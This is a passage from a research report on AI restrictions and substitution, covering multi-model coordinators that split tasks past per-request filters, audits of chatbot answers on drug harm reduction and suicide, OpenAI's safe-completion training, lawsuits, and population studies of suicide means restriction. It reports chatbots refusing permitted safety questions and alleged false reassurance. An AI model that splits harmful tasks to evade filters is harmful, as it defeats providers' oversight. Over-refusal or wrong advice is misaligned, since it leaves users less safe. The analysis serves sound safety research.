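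The matched budget may explain much of the gap between these results and the companies' own. Matching budgets is the right comparison for a business that wants value for money, but a person whose only alternative is to give up may not care that a team of models uses several times as many tokens if it gets the job done. The Fusion and Fugu results may therefore be more relevant to sophisticated adversaries than the average effect of zero.

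### What each provider can see

In the electric bicycle example, the company whose model extracts the sales figures sees a document and a request for some numbers. It doesn't see the report, and it may not know who asked for it. If the coordinator uses models from four companies, each company could check its own part carefully and still be unable to judge the whole.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

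Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility for an outcome that many contributed to. They propose controlled markets in which agents trade services under rules on identity, reputation and record-keeping, with human approval before an agent's output affects the outside world. Such a market could make it possible to trace a task across companies, but it would not constrain someone who runs both the coordinator and a set of open-weight models on private computers.

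Commercial coordinators are easier to supervise because the company that runs one receives the whole request, though customers may see much less. *Beyond One Model* (2026), from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, notes that a hosted combined model hides most of what happens inside. vLLM's routing software shows its operator which models took part and what each step produced.

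### Which restrictions still work

Combined systems most clearly weaken filters that judge one request at a time, since a harmless-looking request may be part of a larger harmful task. They also weaken safety tests and rules that apply to each model separately, such as the EU's compute threshold. They may also weaken account checks if a provider knows only the coordinator's account and not the person using it.

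Filters still work when a coordinator passes on a request without splitting it up. OpenRouter's score for the panel of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 leaves out the same seven tasks that Fable 5's filters blocked, so adding a second model did not get those tasks past the filters.

Withholding a model also keeps it out of every pool. A pool can then replace it only if the remaining models have the necessary abilities between them. If none of the models working on the bicycle report can read Japanese, the report will have no figures from Japanese documents, however well the coordinator divides the work.

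It is harder to tell in advance which abilities a group of models lacks. In one of Sakana AI's examples, two models made different mistakes on a question about a computer game, and both got it wrong. A third attempt solved it by comparing their answers and combining the correct part of each. A developer who tested each model once would have concluded that the models could not answer the question. To find out whether withholding a model still limits what people can do, developers would have to test the available substitutes together, with a generous budget and on the long tasks that DRACO leaves out.

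## Studies of refusal and harm reduction in chatbot answers on drugs and self-harm

The substitutes described so far mostly help people do things they couldn't do alone, but people who ask a chatbot about taking a drug can usually take it without the answer. If the chatbot refuses, they may give up, look elsewhere or take the drug knowing less about its dangers. In the last case, the refusal has made them less safe, even if they never try another model.

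### The arguments for refusing and for answering

A chatbot that refuses can't give dangerous advice. It also avoids seeming to approve, which matters because people may take a calm, practical answer as a sign that their behavior is normal. *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026) gives this worry some support. Researchers sent 39 risky messages to Glow, a chatbot that coaches people through recovery from substance use, and it handled 12 of them badly. When one message described smoking nearly all day to keep functioning, Glow replied that this made "total sense".

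Harm reduction means making a risky activity less dangerous for people who will do it anyway. Its supporters argue that someone who is refused an answer may go ahead with worse information. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a drug. If it refuses, 80 take the drug anyway, each with a 5% chance of serious harm, so about four are seriously harmed. If an accurate answer lowers that chance to 4%, the total is no higher even if all 100 take the drug. But if the answer lowers the chance only to 4.9%, two more people taking the drug would cancel the benefit. The argument therefore depends on how much safer the answer makes each use and how many more uses it leads to.

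### Evidence from drug services

Public health researchers have studied this trade-off for decades. In *Are Needle and Syringe Programmes Associated with a Reduction in HIV Transmission*, Aspinall and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of services that give clean equipment to people who inject drugs. HIV transmission was 34% lower among people who used the services, although the margin of error just included no effect. In the six strongest studies, it was 58% lower.

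The evidence on naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, is also encouraging. Walley and colleagues (2013) studied Massachusetts communities where programmes trained bystanders and gave them naloxone. Compared with communities without a programme, overdose deaths were 27% lower where few people had enrolled and 46% lower where many had.

The main objection is that people may take more drugs if drug use becomes safer. *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) found that American laws widening access to naloxone led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no overall fall in deaths. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) found that new syringe exchanges in the United States cut HIV rates by up to 18% but increased opioid-related deaths. These results conflict with those of the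 more favourable studies, and none of the four was a randomised trial, but the results do show that a service can reduce one harm while increasing another.

This evidence applies only partly to chatbots. A needle exchange provides equipment and puts people in contact with trained staff, while a chatbot provides only text, which may be wrong.

### Why suicide differs from drug use

Accurate information can make drug use safer, but the harm reduction argument does not justify providing accurate information about suicide methods, because that information makes an attempt more dangerous. A person refused by a chatbot might find the same information elsewhere, but even a delay may help. Researchers can test this possibility with population studies of access to suicide methods.

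A chatbot can refuse to describe suicide methods and still ask whether the person is safe and help them reach someone. Refusing to discuss suicide at all would also withhold the methods, but it would leave the person without this help.

Questions about drugs and self-harm overlap. A worried parent and someone planning suicide could both ask whether a medicine is dangerous in large amounts, and their wording may be identical. Self-harm without suicidal intent is also hard to classify. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including a suicide plan but also tips for self-harming more safely, which resemble the advice a drug service gives to adults who inject. A stricter standard for a child is easy to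 defend, but an audit's score depends on which standard the auditors choose.

### Audits of answers about drugs

Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, tested four models in July 2025 with 12 questions about filters that remove impurities and bacteria from drugs before injection. The questions covered general information, possible problems and where to get help in Victoria, Australia. The researchers compared the answers with advice from harm reduction services and awarded up to 60 points for complete, correct information.

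| Model | General information | Problems during use | Local services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 89% | 83% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 11% | 50% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 4 | 7% | 29% | 25% | 18% |

Gemini and ChatGPT answered every question. Llama and DeepSeek refused to answer the basic question of how to use a filter. DeepSeek also advised against filters because of the risk of infection, although filters reduce that risk. This advice was worse than a refusal, because someone who believed it might inject without a filter. ChatGPT also made an error, despite its high score.

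The two models that refused were open-weight, while the two hosted commercial models answered, which is the reverse of the usual displacement argument. A person who left ChatGPT for the standard version of Llama would have got less help with these questions, though an uncensored copy might have answered.

When chatbots refuse, people also miss out on referrals. ChatGPT and Gemini gave contact details for services in two regional towns, but Llama suggested services in Melbourne and DeepSeek suggested none.

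The scores are limited evidence, mainly because the test measured whether answers matched expert advice, not whether they changed how safely people injected drugs. The two researchers who marked the answers also knew which model had written each one, and the researchers asked no follow-up questions. All four models are now old.

### Audits of answers about suicide

In 2025 Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and colleagues published an audit of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) consider this audit the most methodologically robust in their review.

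*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which 13 clinicians rated 30 questions by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None directly answered any question in the highest risk group. ChatGPT directly answered questions in the second-highest group 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

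Gemini's caution also limited its help with the safest questions, such as requests for suicide statistics. It directly answered only 25% of them. ChatGPT erred in both directions, often answering questions about how lethal different methods are but frequently refusing a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

Members of the same team repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models from these three companies and from xAI and Meta. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a total of 30,000 responses to compare each company's own chatbot with the direct connection that outside developers use to build products. The table gives the share of responses that answered the question directly.

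| Clinicians' risk rating | Company's own chatbot | Developer connection |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 100% |
| Low | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 71% | 87% |
| High | 48% | 80% |
| Very high | 5% | 25% |

The models almost always refused the most explicit requests. Three of the very-high-risk questions openly asked for help in carrying out a suicide attempt, and only 3 of the 3,000 responses to them were direct. Of the 138 direct answers that the companies' own chatbots gave to very-high-risk questions, 125 were to a single question.

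The gap between the two columns suggests that risk can shift without anyone choosing a less restricted model. A teenager might confide in a game character that runs on the same model as a chatbot but lacks the chatbot's extra safeguards. Cantor and colleagues tested the developer connection with no added instructions, so real products probably fall between the two columns.

The extra safeguards also blocked some help. When a user asked for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, Grok's public chatbot never gave a direct answer in 100 attempts, while the same model always did through the API. A direct answer can be advice to call a crisis line, so giving fewer direct answers isn't always safer.

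### Chatbots' responses when users decline help

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users decline a referral, using 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times and then changed the subject.

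Every conversation included a referral to outside help, nearly always in the first reply, but the chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

How often a chatbot repeats a referral is an incomplete measure of care, however. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it, but after the subject changed it asked about safety in fewer than 1% of its replies. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it, a question that people trained to help in a suicidal crisis learn to ask.

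Chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This might keep a distressed person talking or make them less likely to contact anyone else. But repeating a phone number ten times might drive the person away. Nepal and colleagues couldn't determine which is worse because they used scripted users. They also accessed the chatbots through developer APIs without added instructions, so the companies' own apps may behave differently.

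Neither California's law nor the evaluation frameworks that Nepal and colleagues reviewed specify what a chatbot should do after a user declines a referral. A developer can therefore meet the referral requirement with its chatbot's first reply, whatever the chatbot does next.

### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle risky questions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse, which made the model depend heavily on its guess about the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that an older OpenAI model fully answered a dangerous question when it was worded neutrally but refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

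Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further prompts, and one grader scores each response for safety while another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the two scores multiplied together:

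reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed but clearly dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer with useful alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give whatever safe help it can.

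Helpfulness includes supporting the user's wellbeing, even if the model doesn't do what the user asked. This brings the method close to harm reduction. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, however, if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise provide.

OpenAI tested safe completions on about 9,000 risky prompts from ChatGPT users. It compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and GPT-5 with the older o3. In the experimental pair, safe completions made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference to safety otherwise. GPT-5's answers were safer than o3's by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones, though the two models differed in many other ways.

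Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the experimental safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding of a preference for partial answers over flat refusals.

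Failures also became less severe. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts, 15% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the answers were scored. The automated grader gave a bare refusal the lowest score and safety education a higher one, so a model could improve its score by adding a warning that the user might ignore. OpenAI also reported results for illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but none for self-harm.

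In the RAND team's two audits, ChatGPT directly answered high-risk suicide questions 78% of the time in late 2024 and about 41% of the time in its public chatbot in March 2026. It frequently refused the request for online resources in the first audit but answered it every time in the second. Training with safe completions should produce both changes, but OpenAI changed much else between the two versions, so the training method may not be the cause.

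### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families blame chatbot answers for a relative's death. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his suicide (Fortune, 2025).

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of respiratory failure after mixing drugs and alcohol. His mother told the US Congress that ChatGPT had assured him the combination was safe, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

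Other cases concern prescribed treatment. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had died sued OpenAI in California. They claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In two other lawsuits, the users survived. One plaintiff says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*), and the other suit alleges that ChatGPT's treatment advice led to a mental health crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

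These are all allegations by relatives or plaintiffs, not court findings. Even a ruling against OpenAI would settle only its legal responsibility in one case and wouldn't show how often such answers do harm.

If the allegations are true, answering can add risk. In Nelson's case, the chatbot allegedly gave false reassurance. A refusal would have avoided that, but an accurate warning could have done more by also telling him about the danger. The epilepsy case better supports refusal. The woman's doctor had prescribed the medicine, so a chatbot that declined to plan a reduction and sent her back to that doctor would have withheld little of value.

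Lawsuits are also more likely to reveal harm from answers than harm from refusals. A family can take the transcript of a harmful answer to court, but has little to present if the chatbot refused with a polite message and a phone number before the person died. Developers therefore have a legal reason to prefer refusals even where answers would save more lives. Tang and colleagues similarly worry that regulation may push companies towards standard responses that are easy to defend in court.

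### What people do after a refusal or a referral

Audits can't show whether anyone acts on an answer. Research on older forms of referral suggests that many people don't follow them. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search engine shows them the number, and that many patients miss follow-up care after leaving an emergency department. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but, on average, haven't changed behaviour.

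A referral to a crisis line or a professional may point to an option the person has already ruled out. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Many had no access to a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. Crisis lines reduce immediate risk for those who call, so the difficulty is getting people to call.

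The interviews by Tang and colleagues suggest some reasons. The user who came to agree with ChatGPT's advice to get professional help lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another avoided crisis lines for fear that the police would turn up. A clinician suggested asking the person which of two services they would prefer, because a choice might prompt them to act.

Even a small improvement in referrals could affect thousands of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. If a better referral led one more in every hundred of them to call a crisis line, that would be 12,000 more callers.

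The few studies that followed real users didn't test refusals. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a small randomised trial in which Jaspr Health, a chatbot built for emergency departments, improved the delivery of recommended care. They also report a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so some of those students might have recovered anyway.

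There is even less evidence on drugs. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* found no studies that evaluated language models as dedicated harm reduction tools in addiction care. So nobody knows how many people take a drug anyway after a chatbot refuses to discuss it, or whether a good answer would make them safer.

Researchers can't ethically leave suicidal people without help to see what happens, but they can compare different kinds of help. With users' consent, researchers could randomly assign a chatbot to respond in one of three ways when someone declines a referral. It could repeat the referral, offer a choice of services or ask what stands in the way. Researchers could ask the next day whether the person had contacted anyone.

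A drug service could run a similar trial, giving some clients a chatbot that answers safety questions and others a chatbot that only refers them to staff. It would need to record both how often clients used drugs and how often they came to harm. Otherwise it could miss a rise in overdoses if infections fell, as Packham found with syringe exchanges.

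## Population studies of restricting access to suicide methods

Few researchers have followed people after a chatbot refused them, but suicide researchers have studied for decades what people do when a method is restricted. Means restriction prevents suicide by making a method harder to reach or less lethal. Coroners and police usually record how and where people died, so researchers can look for displacement, meaning a shift to other methods or places.

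### Substitution or a passing crisis

According to the substitution hypothesis, people who can't use one method will use another, so restricting a method doesn't reduce the number of suicides. The rival hypothesis is that suicidal crises are usually short and people often prefer a particular method, so restricting that method gives the crisis time to pass. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that restriction can save lives even when people switch methods, because more of them survive if the new method is less lethal.

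Some of the evidence that suicidal crises are short comes from survivors. *Suicide in Switzerland* reports that nearly half of them made the attempt less than ten minutes after deciding to die, and that the great majority never try again. People who planned carefully may be less likely to survive, though, so impulsive attempts could be less common than survivors' accounts suggest.

Richard Seiden's 1978 study *Where Are They Now?* avoids part of this problem. It followed 515 people who were stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. However, the people who stopped them may have got them into treatment, which a barrier can't do.

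A suicidal crisis can also return. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed people who had survived self-poisoning and found that some were still dying by suicide almost four decades later. A study that ends a year or two after a restriction could therefore count some postponed deaths as prevented.

### Gas, pesticides and army guns

British homes once used gas that contained a lethal amount of carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide during the 1960s and early 1970s, for reasons unrelated to suicide. In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. But suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups.

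Clark and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that total annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

Sri Lanka restricted pesticides deliberately. Many small farmers keep them at home, and a hospital study described in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* traced 75% of fatal pesticide poisonings to just three products. The government phased these out between 2008 and 2011. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, compared later deaths with a forecast based on the trend from 2001 to 2010. In 2015 there were:

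- 937 fewer pesticide suicides than forecast
- 394 more suicides by other methods
- 495 fewer suicides overall

These figures come from separate statistical models, so they don't add up exactly. For other methods, the paper's table gives 394 and its text gives 645, but 394 fits the overall result better. Rice yields rose over the study period, so the bans don't seem to have harmed farmers much.

Sri Lanka had already banned several pesticides before these. When people switched to other products for self-poisoning, the regulator banned those too as they became common. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the country's suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mainly because of its pesticide bans.

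In Switzerland, a military reform had a similar effect by accident. Militia soldiers there keep their army guns at home between training courses. In 2003 the reform cut the army from about 400,000 troops to 200,000, mainly by discharging men at 33 instead of 43. It also made the guns harder to buy after service. *Suicide in Switzerland* puts the resulting fall in army-issued guns at about 20%.

Researchers compared suicides among men aged 18 to 43 with a forecast based on the years before the reform. Firearm suicides were 2.64 per 100,000 below the forecast and suicides by other methods were 0.48 above it, so about 30 fewer men died each year than forecast. Women of the same age, whom the reform barely affected, showed no significant change.

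The researchers estimated that 22% of the men had substituted another method. This seems to be the rise in suicides by other methods divided by the net fall in suicides (0.48/2.16). Dividing by the firearm suicides prevented instead (0.48/2.64) gives 18%. The margin of error runs from no substitution to about 46%.

### Barriers at bridges

A barrier at one bridge is a harder test of means restriction, because there may be another bridge or a tall building nearby. Toronto completed a barrier on its Bloor Street Viaduct in 2003. *Effect of a Barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on Suicide Rates* (Sinyor and Levitt) found that suicides there fell from 9.3 a year to none over the first four years. But suicides at other bridges rose significantly and the number of suicides by jumping in the city didn't change, which looked like nearly complete displacement.

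The longer follow-up, *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017), compared the 11 years before the barrier with the 11 years after it and had more encouraging results. Only one person died at the viaduct in the second period, and the rise at other bridges had almost disappeared. Adjusted for population, suicides by jumping anywhere in Toronto fell from 57.0 to 51.3 a year, although a fall of this size could be due to chance.

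Sinyor and colleagues suspect that press coverage caused part of the early rise. Toronto's main news outlets published 207 articles about suicide at the viaduct between 1998 and 2003, some of which argued that people would find another way to die. Years with more of these articles tended to precede years with more suicides at bridges and fewer from buildings, but had no significant link with the total. The coverage may therefore have affected where people died more than how many died.

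Auckland provides unusually good evidence that barriers prevent suicides at the site itself, because the city removed one. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* reports that suicides at Grafton Bridge rose from 1.0 to 3.2 per year after the removal, then stopped when the city installed a new barrier in 2003. The number of suicides by jumping across Auckland didn't change. People may have gone elsewhere, or two or three deaths a year may have been too few to show up in the city's total.

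San Francisco finished installing a suicide prevention net at the Golden Gate Bridge in January 2024. *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) reports that confirmed suicides fell by 73%, from 2.48 a month before installation to 0.67 in the first year after it. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports eight deaths in 2024 and four in 2025, all in the first half of the year. Bridge staff and others also intervened more often than before the work began, so the net may not account for the whole decline.

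Shin and colleagues couldn't check whether people had died at other sites or by other methods. That requires a register of every suicide in the area, such as the one in the Australian state of Victoria. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* used this register and found that a barrier on Melbourne's West Gate Bridge ended suicides there and that fewer people across the state died by jumping. Jumping deaths at places other than bridges increased from 93 before the barrier to 143 after it, but these counts aren't adjusted for population growth.

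*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of bridges, cliffs and railways. Restricting access without other interventions reduced suicides at the restricted sites by 91%. The table shows how suicides changed elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the range is the 95% confidence interval.

| Suicides counted | Ratio, after to before | Range |
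|---|---|---|
| Nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| More distant sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| Sites of another or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| All suicides by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| Suicides by other methods | 1.04 | 0.90–1.22 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

The 23% fall in suicides by the same method is good evidence against complete displacement between sites. An earlier analysis of six studies found a 44% rise in suicides at other jumping sites, but a net fall of 28%.

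The last row is much less informative. In Australia, frequently used locations account for only about 1% of all suicides. Even if barriers prevented all those deaths and nobody switched, the ratio for all suicides would be about 0.99. The studies are far too small to distinguish that from no effect.

### Why estimates of substitution differ

Dividing the rise in other suicides by the fall in restricted ones gives a rough substitution rate for each case.

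| Restriction | Fall in restricted suicides | Rise in others | Rough substitution rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, England and Wales | About 2,290 a year | About 270 a year | 12% | 1963 |
| Gas, Scotland | 4.0 per 100,000 | 3.1 per 100,000 | 77% | 1962 |
| Pesticides, Sri Lanka | 937 in 2015 | 394 in 2015 | 42% | Forecast |
| Army guns, Switzerland | 2.64 per 100,000 | 0.48 per 100,000 | 18% | Forecast |
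| Viaduct, Toronto | 8.9 a year | 3.2 a year, by jumping elsewhere | 36% | Previous 11 years |

The Scottish figures come from *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a review of restrictions on poisons. Suicide in Scotland was probably already rising for other reasons, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. This seems more likely than Scots being six times as determined as the English and Welsh. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, examined whether rising suicide rates had hidden the benefit of safer gas in Scotland and the Netherlands.

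Such comparisons can be badly misleading. In Northern Ireland, gas suicides disappeared between 1964 and 1988, but the total suicide rate rose from 5.42 to 9.69 per 100,000 during a period of civil disorder. The same division would suggest that each gas suicide prevented had led to three other suicides.

A forecast is a better counterfactual than the starting level, but only if the earlier trend would have continued. In Sri Lanka, suicides by other methods hardly changed between 2011 and 2015, while pesticide suicides halved. Comparing those two years gives a substitution rate of about 5%. The estimate rises to 42% with Knipe and colleagues' model, which projected that suicides by other methods would keep falling.

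The Swiss figures may instead overestimate how many men switched methods. Suicides by other methods also rose sharply among men aged 44 to 53, whom the reform didn't directly target, so some of the rise among younger men may have been unrelated to guns.

The Toronto result is the most fragile. Suicides by means other than jumping fell by 16% after the barrier went up. If suicides by jumping elsewhere had followed this trend, they would have fallen from about 48 to 40 a year, but they rose to 51. That difference of about 11 a year is larger than the number of deaths prevented at the viaduct, so a sceptic could still argue that all of those deaths moved to other jumping sites. However, jumping may not have followed the same trend as other methods, and the city's total suicide rate fell.

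Economists have made very different assumptions about how many people would switch to another method if access to one were restricted. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* describes three studies of means restriction. One assumed that everyone would switch, one that a few would, and one that nobody would.

The wider literature has weaknesses too. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reviews covering 179 studies and rated 12 of the reviews critically low in quality. Reviews of barriers also tend to count the same few bridges repeatedly. Steeg and colleagues still conclude that several kinds of restriction work, and that bans are the most effective approach to pesticides.

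### When restriction prevents deaths

Restricting a suicide method can reduce suicides most when the method is both common and lethal. Gas in England and Wales and pesticides in Sri Lanka each accounted for a large share of suicides, so total suicides fell substantially even though some people switched to other methods.

The alternatives also need to be less lethal. The rough rates above count only deaths. They leave out people who switched methods and survived, so they may understate switching, but the number of deaths matters more for public health.

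Finally, switching methods must take real effort while the crisis lasts. Most Swiss soldiers had no gun except the army's, so a discharged man who had handed his in would have had to get another. Steeg and colleagues note that households in places with many guns may own several, which could weaken restrictions there. They found only small effects for firearm laws, in studies with serious limitations. *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* lists at least six Canadian studies that found signs of switching to other methods, three of them among men.

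Small obstacles to obtaining a suicide method have had mixed results. After Britain limited the pack size of a common painkiller in 1998, five of six studies found that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31%. The evidence on deaths was less consistent. For pesticides, bans worked better than licensing rules.

### The comparison with friction in AI services

Clarke and Mayhew used the British gas results to argue that removing opportunities could prevent crime in general. They reasoned that if an obstacle can stop something as deeply motivated as suicide, it should be able to stop many crimes without displacing them. The same argument could apply to refusals, filters and account checks, which make AI harder to misuse.

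The comparison with restricting suicide methods is most convincing for opportunistic misusers. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner after an argument may ask a chatbot for a fake intimate image and, after a refusal, calm down before finding another tool. A fraudster, by contrast, still wants money the next morning and has probably set aside time to look for a way around the restriction.

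The comparison is weakest where users can easily switch to an equally good model. A person in crisis may have fixed on a particular bridge, but few people care which model writes their phishing email. Most AI users in Zou's survey had already tried a second assistant, so they wouldn't need to search for one. Restricting one model for easy tasks like this would probably just lead users to switch to another.

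For difficult tasks, a substitute model may be much less capable. An attacker who switches to one may fail halfway through, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. This resembles a switch to a less lethal suicide method, in which the attempt still takes place but does less harm. The benefit may be brief, though, because open-weight models have been catching up within months, whereas British household gas stayed safe.

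People can also share ways around an AI restriction, as the producers of uncensored models do, whereas someone who gets past a bridge barrier doesn't open it for anyone else.

Safer gas also differs from a refusal because nobody had to judge what a customer intended, and people could still cook with it. A refusal filter depends on a guess about who is asking, and it sometimes blocks a security team or gives a person in crisis less help. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is closer to safer gas because it doesn't depend on who is asking.

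AI misusers may differ in how readily they switch to a substitute and how much harm they do, which is another reason not to apply a substitution rate from suicide research to them. Suppose a restriction blocks 80 opportunistic misusers, 20% of whom switch, and 20 professional criminals, 90% of whom switch. Only 34 of the 100 people switch. But if each criminal does ten times as much harm as each opportunist, and the substitute works just as well, 70% of the original harm still occurs.

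## Natural experiments with restricted drugs, websites and crime targets

A suicidal crisis often passes, but many people who misuse AI will still want the same thing the next day. The same is true of many drug users, pornography viewers and burglars, and researchers have studied what they do when a drug, website or target becomes harder to access.

Much of this evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule changes for some people or places and not for others. The Swiss army reform, for example, took guns from younger men and barely affected women of the same age. Suppose a state passes a law and visits to a website there fall from 100 to 60, while in a similar state without the law they fall from 100 to 90. The law's estimated effect is a fall of 30, because visits would probably have fallen by 10 without it. This estimate is accurate only if visits in the two states would otherwise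 have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether visits in the two states rose and fell together before the law.

### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin is a prescription opioid that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped supplying the old one to pharmacies. Reported misuse fell by about 40% by 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after roughly a decade with little change.

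The new pill replaced the old one everywhere, so there was no unaffected state for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse before 2010, since the change should matter most where misuse was most common. Until then, heroin deaths had followed nearly identical paths in high-misuse and low-misuse states. Afterwards they rose faster in the high-misuse states, by 3.1 per 100,000 for each percentage point of misuse that the new pill removed. The total number of overdose deaths didn't change measurably.

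In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), Evans, Lieber and Power found that heroin deaths began rising the month after the original OxyContin was withdrawn, and rose more in areas where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. They estimate that the reformulation led to one additional heroin death for each opioid death it prevented.

Not every user switched to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which 33% replaced it with other drugs and about 70% of that group chose heroin, or roughly 23% of the whole sample. The sample was small and came from treatment programmes, but it suggests how a minority of users could cancel the benefit by moving to a more dangerous drug.

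The main challenge to these findings is that heroin use began rising before 2010, which led Compton and others to conclude in a 2016 review that the reformulation wasn't the main cause of the epidemic. Alpert and colleagues found a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007, but argue that it can't explain the sharp break in 2010. Their results held when they left out Florida, which was cracking down on clinics that prescribed opioids freely. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general didn't. Their estimate that the reformulation explains up to 80% of the rise from 2010 to 2013 is less secure, because it extrapolates from differences between states to the whole country.

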